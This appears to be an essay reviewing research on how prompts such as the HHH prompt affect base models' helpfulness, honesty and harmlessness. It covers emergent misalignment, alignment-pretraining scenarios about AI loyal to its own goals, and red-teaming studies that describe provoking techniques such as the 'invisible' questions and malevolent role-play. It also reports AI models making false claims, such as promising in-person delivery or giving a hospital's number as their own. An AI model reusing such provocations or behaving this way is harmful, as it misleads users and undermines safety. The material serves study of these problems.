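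The two explanations are easier to tell apart when a request is dangerous. The HHH prompt contains no refusals of such requests, and its assistant is polite and willing nearly throughout. A model that copied this manner would politely explain how to build a bomb, whereas one that inferred a conscientious character would probably decline, because such characters do so elsewhere in its training text. Askell and colleagues found that the prompt improved their models' choices on questions about harm, and took this as a sign of generalisation.

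Their result supports inference, but not decisively. The models chose between answers the researchers had written, which is easier than composing a refusal. In ordinary text, polite, measured wording is also probably less common around harmful material, so a model that copied only the tone might still favour the harmless answer.

The inference account also has difficulty with refusals. A character who would refuse to help with a bomb could have written the fourteen conversations, but so could one who cheerfully helps with anything. If both are equally likely to give the advice about pasta, that demonstration doesn't change the odds between them, and fourteen like it would leave the odds as they were after pretraining. The conversation about housewives might favour the first character slightly, since the assistant at least declines to take a side.

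*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes an experiment on ambiguous demonstrations. The task was to complete pairs, such as a country and its sport, after two, four or eight demonstrations. Some sets of demonstrations fitted several possible rules, while others pointed clearly to one. The clear sets gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally widened with more demonstrations. If the same holds for conversations, adding one example of a refusal would improve safety more than adding fourteen polite conversations about cooking.

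A model can also infer the wrong details about the character it is playing. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They suggest such details come from the human characters in pretraining text. Their example is a tuned model, but it shows how inferring a plausible character can lead to false claims that nobody demonstrated.

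The two explanations also suggest different effects of model size. Copying labels and tone is fairly easy, so if that's all the prompt achieves, the benefit should appear in small models and then level off. Working out how an unfamiliar character would handle a new request is harder, so if the prompt gets the model to do that, the benefit should keep growing as models get larger.

Askell and colleagues found that the prompt improved harmlessness more in larger models. They weren't surprised, because earlier work had found that in-context learning improves with size. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language, accuracy rose from 60 per cent with 4 layers to 81 per cent with 12 and 85 per cent with 16. The two larger models predicted ordinary text equally well, so better general prediction doesn't explain the gain from 12 to 16 layers.

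Size isn't the only factor, though. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96 per cent with about as many parameters as the smallest of those models, perhaps because its design suits the artificial language. Larger models may also be better at imitating style, so the trend with size is weaker evidence for inference than the behaviour on harmful requests is.

### From narrow examples to broad behaviour

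If demonstrations are evidence about a character, a few examples of bad behaviour on one subject should make the model behave worse on others. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, where researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that training models on bad advice in a single field led to misbehaviour well outside it. Training on good advice in the same fields, in a similar format, did not, so the format alone can't explain the difference.

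Marks and colleagues interpret this as inference about character, because a person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Their best evidence is that the broad misbehaviour disappears when the training data contains the same insecure code but the user explicitly asks for it. The request changes what the code implies about the person writing it, whereas a model that only copied what the assistant wrote should have ended up equally bad in both cases.

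Researchers have found something similar in prompts. Afonin and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, report that narrow examples in a model's context can produce broadly misaligned behaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran what amounts to the HHH prompt in reverse. They put evil answers to eight questions in front of 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the replies were, from 0 to 100. Averaged over four tuned models, the results were:

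| Method | Average evil score |
|---|---|
| Eight evil demonstrations | 17.5 |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 |
| Instruction to act evil | 49.9 |

The demonstrations affected replies to requests that had nothing to do with the eight questions. They don't test whether narrow examples have broad effects, because the answers were openly evil and the questions covered more than one subject. The instruction contained no answers to copy, yet it had nearly three times the effect of the demonstrations. This counts somewhat against the copying explanation, but tuned models are trained to follow instructions, and a base model might respond quite differently.

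Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. Their fine-tuned models misbehaved less as prompts became less similar to the training data, as measured by the base model's internal activations. Rewriting the data in another format without changing the content, for example turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misbehaviour by about half. So format matters a good deal in fine-tuning, though it doesn't explain everything.

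*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also finds that the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a persona in the domain it was trained on predicts the rate in other domains. The relationship holds reasonably well for models that weren't used to fit it, and it is tighter for sycophancy than for unsafe behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that this spread across domains depends on how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the model's default one.

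Li and colleagues found no such fading with demonstrations, and they present prompting as a more general change of persona. But they measured distance from the insecure-code data, not from the eight demonstrations, so their results don't settle this. On average, the demonstrations had more effect on prompts further from the code. Those prompts may well have been ordinary conversational questions, much like the ones in the demonstrations. If so, the effect could still fade with distance from the demonstrations.

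## Effects on fixed tests of helpfulness, honesty and harm

In a fixed test, a model answers the same questions with and without the prompt, so a difference in score should come from the prompt. Askell and colleagues ran several such tests on seven base models of the same basic design, with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Each model was roughly four times the size of the one before, and all were trained on 400 billion tokens. The prompt helped on most tests, and it usually helped the largest models most. The researchers published nearly all of these results as graphs, which show the direction of an effect more clearly than its size.

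### Choosing between two answers

The main test consists of about 200 comparisons, each with a query, a better response and a worse one. About fifty concern helpfulness, fifty honesty and fifty harmlessness, and the rest are labelled "other". The researchers calculate which response the model ranks higher, without having it write anything. Its score is the share of comparisons in which it ranks the better response higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

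It isn't obvious how to decide which response a model favours. The total probability of a response shrinks with every token, so short responses have an advantage. The usual remedy is to average over the tokens, but then a stock phrase can still win because it is fairly probable after any question at all. Askell and colleagues instead compared the probability of a response a after the query q with its probability without the query:

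I(a,q) = log[P(a|q)/P(a)]

The following numbers are invented:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| log P(a\|q) | −20 | −12 |
| log P(a) | −32 | −16 |
| Number of tokens | 10 | 8 |
| Average log probability per token | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| I(a,q) | 12 | 4 |

B has the higher average per token (−1.5 against −2.0). The formula ranks A higher because the query makes A about 163,000 times more probable, but B only about 55 times more probable. B might be a generic offer to help, while A addresses the user's question.

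The researchers found the formula useful when responses differ greatly in length. It changed their scores significantly, but it also makes them harder to interpret. When a model writes a reply, only P(a|q) determines how likely each response is, so a model with the numbers in the table would write B about 3,000 times as often as A. A high score means that queries raise the probability of the better responses, but a user might still never see them.

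The formula probably makes the harm comparisons harder. A polite refusal is often a stock phrase, whereas a harmful answer tends to repeat words from the query, and the query makes those words much more probable. If the prompt only made polite phrases more likely everywhere, it would raise both P(a|q) and P(a), and the score would hardly change, provided the researchers kept the prompt in place for both.

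The prompt raised accuracy on the whole set of comparisons and made accuracy rise faster with model size. It also raised accuracy on the harm comparisons, although none of the fourteen conversations shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, partly because the researchers did not try to separate good behaviour from ability. A model with more knowledge can more easily pick the better of two explanations, regardless of how well it behaves.

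The models scored highest on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found a bit ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. The honesty comparisons reward accuracy, humble wording, referring people to a better source and declining to give inaccurate information. The HHH prompt demonstrates humble wording and referrals at length, so a model could score higher on these comparisons by imitating the assistant's manner, without getting better at judging what it knows.

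Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, who wrote the prompt, also helped write the test. The test is small as well. With fifty items, a score of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so modest differences within one category could be due to chance. An upward trend across several model sizes is more convincing than any single score.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a public set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. In one example, the model is told that people speak French in France, English in England and Welsh in Wales, and must say what they speak in Austria. The tempting answer is "Austrian". Larger models were expected to do worse because they imitate human text more closely, and they did in several model families. In the multiple-choice version, each question has between 2 and 13 possible answers, only one of them correct, and guessing scores 22.6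 per cent.

Askell and colleagues used this task to test a distilled model, which they had trained to behave as if the HHH prompt were present. By the standard scoring method, it did slightly better than the plain model at the largest sizes, and larger models seemed to be more accurate than smaller ones. The researchers corrected an earlier version of this result because they had set up the task in a very unusual way. They also tried three ways of scoring the answers, which gave very different scores but nearly the same trend with model size.

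It is tempting to credit the prompt with reversing a harmful trend, but the Gopher models improved with size without any example conversations. Rae and colleagues gave them a one-line description of a knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions, followed by the question and its possible answers. They also tried putting ten other TruthfulQA questions, with their correct answers, in front of each question:

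| Parameters | No examples | Ten TruthfulQA examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 billion | 29.5% | 43.7% |

The ten examples did not help the two smaller models, but they raised the largest model's score by 14 points. Askell and colleagues mention a similar finding in a footnote. Prompting with TruthfulQA's own examples improved performance much more than the HHH prompt did, which they had written before the test was available. They concluded that the weakness TruthfulQA exposes isn't a difficult alignment problem on its own.

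The gain may instead have come from the model recognising trick questions, since ten examples are enough to show that the familiar-sounding answer is usually wrong. A model could use this pattern to score well on similar questions without becoming more truthful about anything else. Even with the examples, the largest Gopher model got more than half of the questions wrong.

### Toxicity with and without the HHH prompt

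For the toxicity test, Askell and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half labelled toxic and half non-toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every opening, each up to 20 tokens long. An open-source classifier then scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

Without the prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size after both kinds of opening, but with the prompt it fell. After toxic openings, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, and the reduction became substantial only at around 13 billion parameters.

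Most continuations scored near the bottom of the toxicity scale, with a smaller cluster near the top and fewer in between, a pattern the average does not show. Larger models produced more continuations in the toxic cluster, and the prompt partly reversed this increase in the largest model. So the prompt mainly made toxic continuations rarer, and did much less to make each one milder.

For a public product, the worst reply may matter more than the average one. The researchers also took the highest score among each opening's 25 continuations and averaged these across openings. After toxic openings, the prompt lowered this average in the larger models but raised it in the smaller ones. The results vary widely and don't change smoothly with model size, but they are a reason not to assume that a prompt can do no harm.

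The prompted models also received an explicit request for a non-toxic completion, which accounts for an unknown part of the benefit. The classifier also makes errors. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, it scores the toxic one higher about 94 per cent of the time, and its scores correlate at 0.83 with those of Perspective API, the tool that most researchers use. But people often disagree about what is toxic, and the labels used to train such classifiers can be biased against minorities. Askell and colleagues add that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity can reduce it much more. Developers can train a model further on non-toxic text, filter its pretraining data, or steer it away from toxic words as it writes.

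Toxicity is also a narrow kind of harm. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so polite instructions for making a bomb would get a very low toxicity score.

### Gopher with and without its dialogue prompt

Rae and colleagues had Gopher and five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters, continue about 10,000 openings from the same collection without the dialogue prompt. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. Larger models responded more toxically to toxic openings, but the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters.

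One example, which opens by accusing a well-known American politician of being a racist and a sexist, suggests why. The two smallest models drift into garbled election news and score about 0.1, while Gopher continues fluently with a list of further accusations. The larger model is better at continuing text in the same spirit, which is what its training rewards.

The increase with size depends on the measure, however. When the researchers averaged the highest score among 25 continuations, there was no clear trend:

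| Parameters | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 117 million | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 417 million | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 280 billion | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Another model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on different web text, scored 0.70 and 0.43, the same as the smallest model in the table. The choice of training text can evidently matter as much as a large change in size.

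To test the prompted models, Rae and colleagues selected 2,000 questions from the collection, ranging from mild to very toxic, and entered each one as the user's message. The toxicity of the replies no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards, it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions, where it stayed near the level of the smallest model. The researchers suggest that the rules text, which describes Gopher as respectful, polite and inclusive, has more influence on larger models.

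The two conditions used different inputs, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A model can reply calmly to a hostile question without breaking the pattern of the text, which is harder to do when finishing a hostile sentence. Trends with model size are safer to compare because each condition used the same inputs for every model.

Rae and colleagues regard the Anthropic results as evidence that the effect is reliable across models and classifiers. The two tests make up for some of each other's faults. Anthropic used the same openings in both conditions but added a request for non-toxic text, whereas the rules in DeepMind's prompt asked only for general good manners. In both tests, though, the prompt also turned loose text into a conversation with an assistant, so neither test separates the effect of good examples from the effect of that change. Both also use fixed inputs, whereas people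 who set out to provoke a model can adapt to its replies.

### What people preferred

Askell and colleagues also collected about 6,000 judgements from contractors who chatted with two models at once. The contractors asked for help with any text-based task they liked. After each message they saw a reply from each model, in random order and at the same speed, and chose the more helpful and honest one. This table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the smaller model when both had the full HHH prompt:

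| Smaller model | Against 800M | Against 3B | Against 13B | Against 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 34 | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| 800M | – | 40 | 26 | 25 |
| 3B | – | – | 34 | 34 |
| 13B | – | – | – | 45 |

Contractors' preference for a model's answers rose steadily with its size up to 13 billion parameters, then almost stopped rising. The 13B and 52B models did about equally well against the smaller ones, and the 52B model won only 55 per cent of direct comparisons with the 13B model. Askell and colleagues don't believe that the two are equally capable. They attribute the result to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. That is plausible, because telling a good answer from a very good one takes time and often knowledge of the subject.

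A model given a single example conversation beat a model of the same size given the full prompt 44 per cent of the time at 13B and 47 per cent at 52B. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of games. By that measure, the other thirteen conversations and the rules text added about 42 points at 13B and 21 at 52B. Increasing the model's size from 3B to 13B added 115 points, and increasing it from 13B to 52B added 35.

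Some of this could be chance. If the 6,000 judgements were spread evenly over the 14 pairs of models, each pair would have about 430, and its win rate would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The 13B result would then be about two and a half standard errors from a tie, but the 52B result only a little over one. Each conversation also produced several judgements, so they aren't fully independent. In their list of findings, Askell and colleagues say that people significantly preferred the prompted models, but in the caption of their graph they call the preference slight, which fits the numbers better.

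These results underestimate what a prompt does for a raw model, since the weaker model had an example conversation too. They also provide no evidence about harm, because the contractors came with ordinary tasks and were not told to prefer the safer reply.

### The alignment tax

Measures that improve a model's behaviour can make it worse at ordinary tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. The tax from a prompt is easy to measure, because the same model can be tested with and without the prompt. Askell and colleagues did this for programming and text prediction.

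The programming tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, require a model to write short Python functions. The models tested had additional training on Python code. The smaller models wrote significantly worse code with the HHH prompt, presumably because its thousands of words on unrelated topics such as pasta and parenting interfered with the task. The 13B and 52B models wrote noticeably better code with the prompt.

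The prompt may not explain the whole bonus. In the prompted condition, the task appeared as a user's request for help with a function, and the assistant's reply already contained the words "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct", which the unprompted models did not see. If a model infers what kind of writer it is continuing, it should write better code after this claim, because functions that someone has tested usually work. The assistant hadn't tested anything, so some of the improvement may have come from a false claim it was made to give about itself.

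The other test, Lambada, measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from a story. In the prompted version, the user asks for a story and the assistant offers a draft. The prompt reduced accuracy slightly, by an amount that didn't depend much on the size of the model. This doesn't quite fit the claim that large models lose almost nothing from the prompt, which is based mainly on the programming results.

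Formatting affected Lambada scores far more than the prompt did. The original version of the test is in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, and models did much worse on it than on a tidied version. Askell and colleagues point out that this could count as a failure of alignment, since a helpful assistant shouldn't become less capable because someone typed carelessly. They found that the HHH prompt didn't narrow the gap between the formats.

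### Newer models and what they have read about AI

The base models of 2021 were trained on much less text about AI assistants than current ones are. To study how such text affects behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

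In the main tests, every question to a base model began by telling it that it was an artificial intelligence. Some of the models had also read millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of their training text, in which AI systems faced scenarios like those in the test. The percentages of misaligned choices were:

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
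| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The same short introduction led to very different choices, depending on what the model had read about AI systems. This supports the idea that a prompt selects a character and that pretraining determines what the character is like. It also suggests that a prompt written in 2021 could work better or worse on a newer base model for reasons unrelated to the prompt. However, the model trained on ordinary web text was not far from choosing at random, which would give 50 per cent. The models were also too small for realistic tests in which an AI system must carry out its plans.

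The study also provides some of the measurements missing from the argument over *the void* about whether gloomy writing on AI still affects a model after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical further training to act as assistants, then told them that they were helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one also trained on documents about aligned AI, so the effect of good examples survived the later training. Documents about misaligned AI had a less consistent effect. A model trained on them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 21 per cent of the time, less often than the ordinary model, while models trained on them only near the end did so 42 or 43 per cent of the time.

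With the tuned models, the researchers also varied the description at the start of the prompt. They included Meta's Llama-2 and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The percentages of misaligned choices, in the scenarios that the documents covered, were:

| Tuned model | No description | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
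| Web text plus aligned AI | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.1 | 29.6 | 18.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17.3 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 15.2 | 13.6 | 13.3 |

Adding three adjectives to the prompt made a large difference to Llama-2 and almost none to OLMo-3. Calling the model trained on ordinary web text an AI assistant made it perform worse, and the adjectives did little more than offset this. Testing only Llama-2 would make this kind of prompt seem much more effective.

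None of these results shows whether the 2021 pattern holds for current base models. In their misalignment tests, Tice and colleagues always began by telling a base model what it was, usually an AI, so they have no score for a base model without an introduction. Each introduction is a single sentence of rules text with no demonstrations. Their models are all about the same size, so the tests can't show whether a prompt still helps larger models more.

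## Effects when people try to provoke harmful answers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models. The workers could follow up when they noticed a weak reply, which a fixed test can't do. They made 38,961 attacks. The HHH prompt had made the larger models less toxic on fixed tests, but it gave them no measurable protection against these attacks.

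### The red-teaming task

Each worker wrote a short description of a planned attack, then chatted with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. The researchers told workers to be creative, keep each attack to a single topic and avoid obvious profanity. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. The researchers assigned models at random, and workers didn't know which one they were attacking. All but 17 of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

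After each message, the assistant offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave workers twice as many chances to find a harmful reply. It also produced pairs of replies for training a preference model, which scores replies in context and gives more harmful ones lower scores. The researchers didn't define harm, so the preference model learned whatever the workers considered harmful.

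At the end of a conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more 0s than 4s. Workers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks.

The researchers also calculated a minimum harmlessness score for each attack. The preference model scores each of the assistant's replies in light of the preceding conversation, and the lowest score becomes the score for the attack. In a hypothetical attack where four replies score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and 0.9, the minimum is −2.1, although the mean is 0.1. The minimum makes sense for a safety test because a single bad reply decides the result. Using the mean instead didn't significantly change the findings.

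People often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among them and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the figure to 0.49.

### Four kinds of assistant

The workers attacked four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes. This table gives the number of attacks on each:

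| Assistant | How it produces replies | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one example conversation | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | Base model with the HHH prompt | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best of sixteen | Prompted model, with the preference model choosing among its replies | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Human feedback | Prompted model trained further to get high preference scores | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

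The best-of-sixteen assistant wrote sixteen replies to every message and showed the worker the two that the preference model rated least harmful. This method, called rejection sampling, is slow because the model writes fourteen replies that nobody sees. The human-feedback assistant instead learned to write high-scoring replies directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes more computation in training but much less in use.

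The prompted 52B model received far more attacks than any other because the researchers used the workers' choices between its replies to train the preference model.

### The prompt made no clear difference

Ganguli and colleagues plotted the average scores of all twelve models but didn't print the values. They describe these patterns:

| Assistant | Self-rated success of attacks | Minimum harmlessness score |
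|---|---|---|
| Plain | Much the same as for prompted models | No trend with size |
| Prompted | Much the same as for plain models | No trend with size |
| Best of sixteen | Lowest of the four | High at every size |
| Human feedback | No clear trend with size | Rises with size, matching best of sixteen at 52B |

The prompt didn't help at any size, and at 52B the plain model's minimum harmlessness score was better than the prompted model's.

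In the best-of-sixteen results, the preference model selected from sixteen replies that the prompted model had written. The prompted model must therefore often have been able to write a fairly harmless reply to an attack, but it didn't do so reliably. The prompt may have created this ability or only preserved it. Ganguli and colleagues add that the selected replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive, so these assistants were probably less useful too.

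The other two methods didn't make the models safe either. Their harmlessness scores still had long tails of harmful conversations, and this measure favoured the RLHF models because they were trained to maximise the same kind of score. Anthropic staff also found that an RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character. The workers' data contained no attacks of this type.

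### Were the attacks simply harder?

Ganguli and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the conflict with the fixed tests, which is that the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts may be less adversarial than people in conversation.

The best evidence comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022), which tested Dialogue-Prompted Gopher with questions written by another copy of Gopher. The second copy had no dialogue prompt. It continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone until the researchers had half a million different questions. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive.

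Perez and colleagues also trained the questioner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the reply was offensive. In the most aggressive version, more than 40 per cent of questions got an offensive reply. The target and its prompt were the same as before, so the new questions alone raised the rate of offensive replies about elevenfold.

The word "invisible" appeared in 78 per cent of those questions, most of which asked what Gopher would do if nobody could see it. The questioner had found one weakness and kept using it. A fixed test averages over many inputs, so a prompt that removes most of a model's weaknesses will do well on it, even though an attacker needs only one that remains.

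This fits the Anthropic result but doesn't prove the explanation, because Perez and colleagues didn't report how often Gopher gave offensive replies without its dialogue prompt. Their experiment shows how much the choice of questions matters, but it doesn't show whether harder questions cancel out the benefit of a prompt or just raise every model's failure rate.

The toxicity test and the red-teaming may also have captured different kinds of harm. Anthropic's fixed toxicity test measured rude and hateful language. In the red-teaming data, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Among the five most common types of attack, those seeking non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating, succeeded relatively often. If the HHH prompt mainly makes a model more polite, it could lower the toxicity scores and still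 do little to prevent harmful advice in polite language. Ganguli and colleagues don't make this argument, and testing it would require success rates by type of attack for the plain models, which they didn't publish.

### The baseline already had an example

Each plain model had a three-turn example conversation in its context, while the baseline in the fixed toxicity test had none.

Anthropic's earlier experiment with friendly contractors is a closer comparison. Its baseline also had one example, and contractors only slightly preferred the full prompt. In both live experiments, the other thirteen conversations added little, so part of the apparent conflict may come from different baselines. This is an inference, since Ganguli and colleagues describe the plain model as a control with no explicit safety measure and don't examine how much its single example achieves.

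This explanation is a strong candidate, though it can't be complete. If one example already supplied most of the benefit, both kinds of model should be much safer under attack than a base model with only role labels, but the study didn't include attacks on such a model.

### Choosing the worse reply

The task favoured the attacker, who saw two replies at each turn and picked the worse one. In a four-turn conversation, the model had eight chances to fail. If each reply is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is harmful is:

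P(at least one harmful reply) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

A success rate of 35 per cent corresponds to a p of about 5 per cent. If the prompt halved p, the success rate would fall to 19 per cent, and thousands of attacks would be enough to detect that difference easily. Extra chances to fail therefore can't hide a large benefit on their own, at least at this success rate.

The replies aren't independent, however. The worker chose the worse of two replies, which then became part of the conversation the model had to continue. The demonstrations were further back, and they now conflicted with more recent evidence of the assistant's character.

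Perez and colleagues had one model play a provoking user while prompted Gopher replied, in conversations of up to eight turns on each side. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of several methods. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A reply was also more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been.

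The provoking model, which plays the user, may cause some of that pattern. A run of offensive replies is more likely when it has found an effective line of attack, which it will probably continue. The figures don't separate this from the effect of Gopher's own words. Perez and colleagues conclude that a system should end an offensive conversation as soon as possible, which would help in either case.

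In the Anthropic study, the same selection applied to every model, so it would hide the prompt's benefit only if a bad reply did more damage to a prompted model or removed the difference between prompted and unprompted models. The simple Bayesian account predicts the opposite, that the fourteen demonstrations matter most under provocation. Ganguli and colleagues don't discuss whether the selection explains the null result. They could have tested this by comparing only the first replies in each conversation, before any bad reply was in the context.

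### No example of a refusal

The lack of refusals in the HHH prompt may also have mattered, because many of the workers' attacks were dangerous requests. Ganguli and colleagues don't propose this explanation either, but the Gopher experiments give it some support.

Perez and colleagues sorted the questions that had produced offensive replies into 100 groups and found that Gopher often accepted dubious premises. If a question assumed that Gopher would do something unethical given the chance, the model described what it would do. They suggest that the prompt or the training data include more examples in which a speaker rejects the other's premise or refuses to answer.

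The prompt that Rae and colleagues gave Gopher showed it declining political questions. Gopher evidently still didn't decline every question that invited bad behaviour, but without a comparison between prompts it's impossible to tell how many failures the example refusals prevented.

The missing refusals would explain why a prompt gives little protection. They are a weaker explanation for the conflict with the fixed tests, where the same prompt improved the models' choices on questions about harm, although choosing an answer is easier than writing one.

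### Who made the attacks

About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. If the most effective workers spent more time on the prompted models, those models would look more vulnerable to attack than they were.

Ganguli and colleagues tested this with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that estimates a separate starting level for each worker:

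outcome = worker + platform + harmfulness of plan + size + assistant + (size × assistant)

The outcome is the self-rating or the minimum harmlessness score. The worker term accounts for differences in average skill, and the preference model measured how harmful a worker's written plan was. The final term lets the assistant's effect vary with model size. The main results held after these adjustments, so a few prolific workers probably do not explain them.

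The regression can't correct for attacks that barely tested the models. Because workers earned more by finishing more conversations, some reused a template that asked for insults and changed only the target. A request that always worked or always failed would produce the same result with either prompt, making the two kinds of assistant look more alike. Ganguli and colleagues mention the templates as a quality problem but don't link them to the null result.

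### Uneven numbers of attacks

There were more than twelve times as many attacks on the prompted 52B model as on the plain one. Uneven numbers don't bias a comparison by themselves, and the additional attacks make this one slightly more precise. If attacks were independent and 35 per cent succeeded, the difference between the two models' success rates would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points if there had been 1,414 attacks on each.

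The study should have detected a fall from 35 to 30 per cent, even allowing for some similarity between attacks by the same worker. It could have missed a small benefit, but is unlikely to have missed one large enough to make prompting a dependable defence.

The numbers are uneven because the preference model was trained on attacks on the prompted 52B model. This is more worrying than the unevenness itself, because the preference model then scored that same model's replies. Its training data included many examples of the prompted model's bad behaviour but none of the plain model's, so it might have detected the prompted model's failures more readily and given them lower scores.

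That could explain why the prompted model scored worse than the plain one only at 52B. The explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for the workers' own ratings, which didn't depend on the preference model and also showed no discernible difference between plain and prompted models.

The order in which the models were attacked may also affect the comparison. The researchers needed a preference model before they could build the best-of-sixteen and human-feedback assistants, so many of the attacks on the prompted model must have come first. The regression adjusts for each worker's average skill but not for improvement with practice. If workers improved, the later assistants faced more skilled attackers, and the advantage of human feedback might be larger than it appears. The plain models needed no preference data, so it's harder to say how timing affected their comparison with the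 prompted ones.

Distilled copies of the prompted models could also, in principle, be easier to push out of character than the originals, though there is no direct evidence that they are. The researchers made these copies, like the one in the TruthfulQA test, to save space in the context window. They had previously found minimal differences between the copies and the originals, but those checks didn't involve people trying to provoke the model.

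### Harms the prompt didn't cover

Besides giving offensive replies, prompted Gopher sometimes gave out phone numbers. Perez and colleagues asked it 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 replies contained a number. Of the 2,790 distinct numbers, 479 appeared in Gopher's training data. About 200 of these belonged to helplines, including ones for suicide and poisoning, and Gopher sometimes gave them in the wrong context. It also gave a hospital's number as its own.

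Giving a hospital's phone number as its own is dishonest as well as harmful, because the assistant has no phone. A base model's training data contains many conversations in which a person asks for a number and gets one, and the written rules about being polite and inclusive don't make that continuation unlikely. Replies can also contain private information that nobody asked for. Among the replies to the half-million general questions, 1,709 repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. In 821 of these cases, the passage occurred only once in that data.

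The prompt may even have introduced a bias. Perez and colleagues had Gopher answer questions about many groups of people and counted the offensive replies for each. Gopher spoke favourably of Jains and Sufi Muslims but was often offensive about majority groups such as white men. The researchers suggest that the prompt led Gopher to favour minorities whose values matched the prompt's wording, and they recommend adding an example in which Gopher discusses a majority and a minority with equal respect. Their explanation is plausible, but they would have needed to run the same questions without the prompt to confirm it.

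### A prompted model and a trained one

DeepMind also had people try to provoke harmful answers from a prompted version of Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and from Sparrow, the assistant it developed from Chinchilla. To train Sparrow, DeepMind divided good behaviour into separate rules, asked raters about each one, and used their judgements for reinforcement learning.

DeepMind (2022) reported that participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. This agrees with the Anthropic study, in which human feedback protected the larger models but the HHH prompt had not.

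The 24 per cent isn't comparable with the 35 per cent in Anthropic's study, where workers judged their own success and had no fixed rules to make the model break. It also doesn't show that the dialogue prompt was useless, because measuring the prompt's effect would require the same people to attack a third model without it.

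## URIAL: three styled examples and a list of rules

Lin and colleagues compared models trained as assistants with their base models, one token at a time, to see how the training changed their writing. They found few differences, mostly in stylistic words, so they wrote a prompt to give base models the same style, called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment).

### Ranking a tuned model's words

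The comparison has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. The researchers sort the base model's candidates for the next token by probability and find the tuned model's choice in the list.

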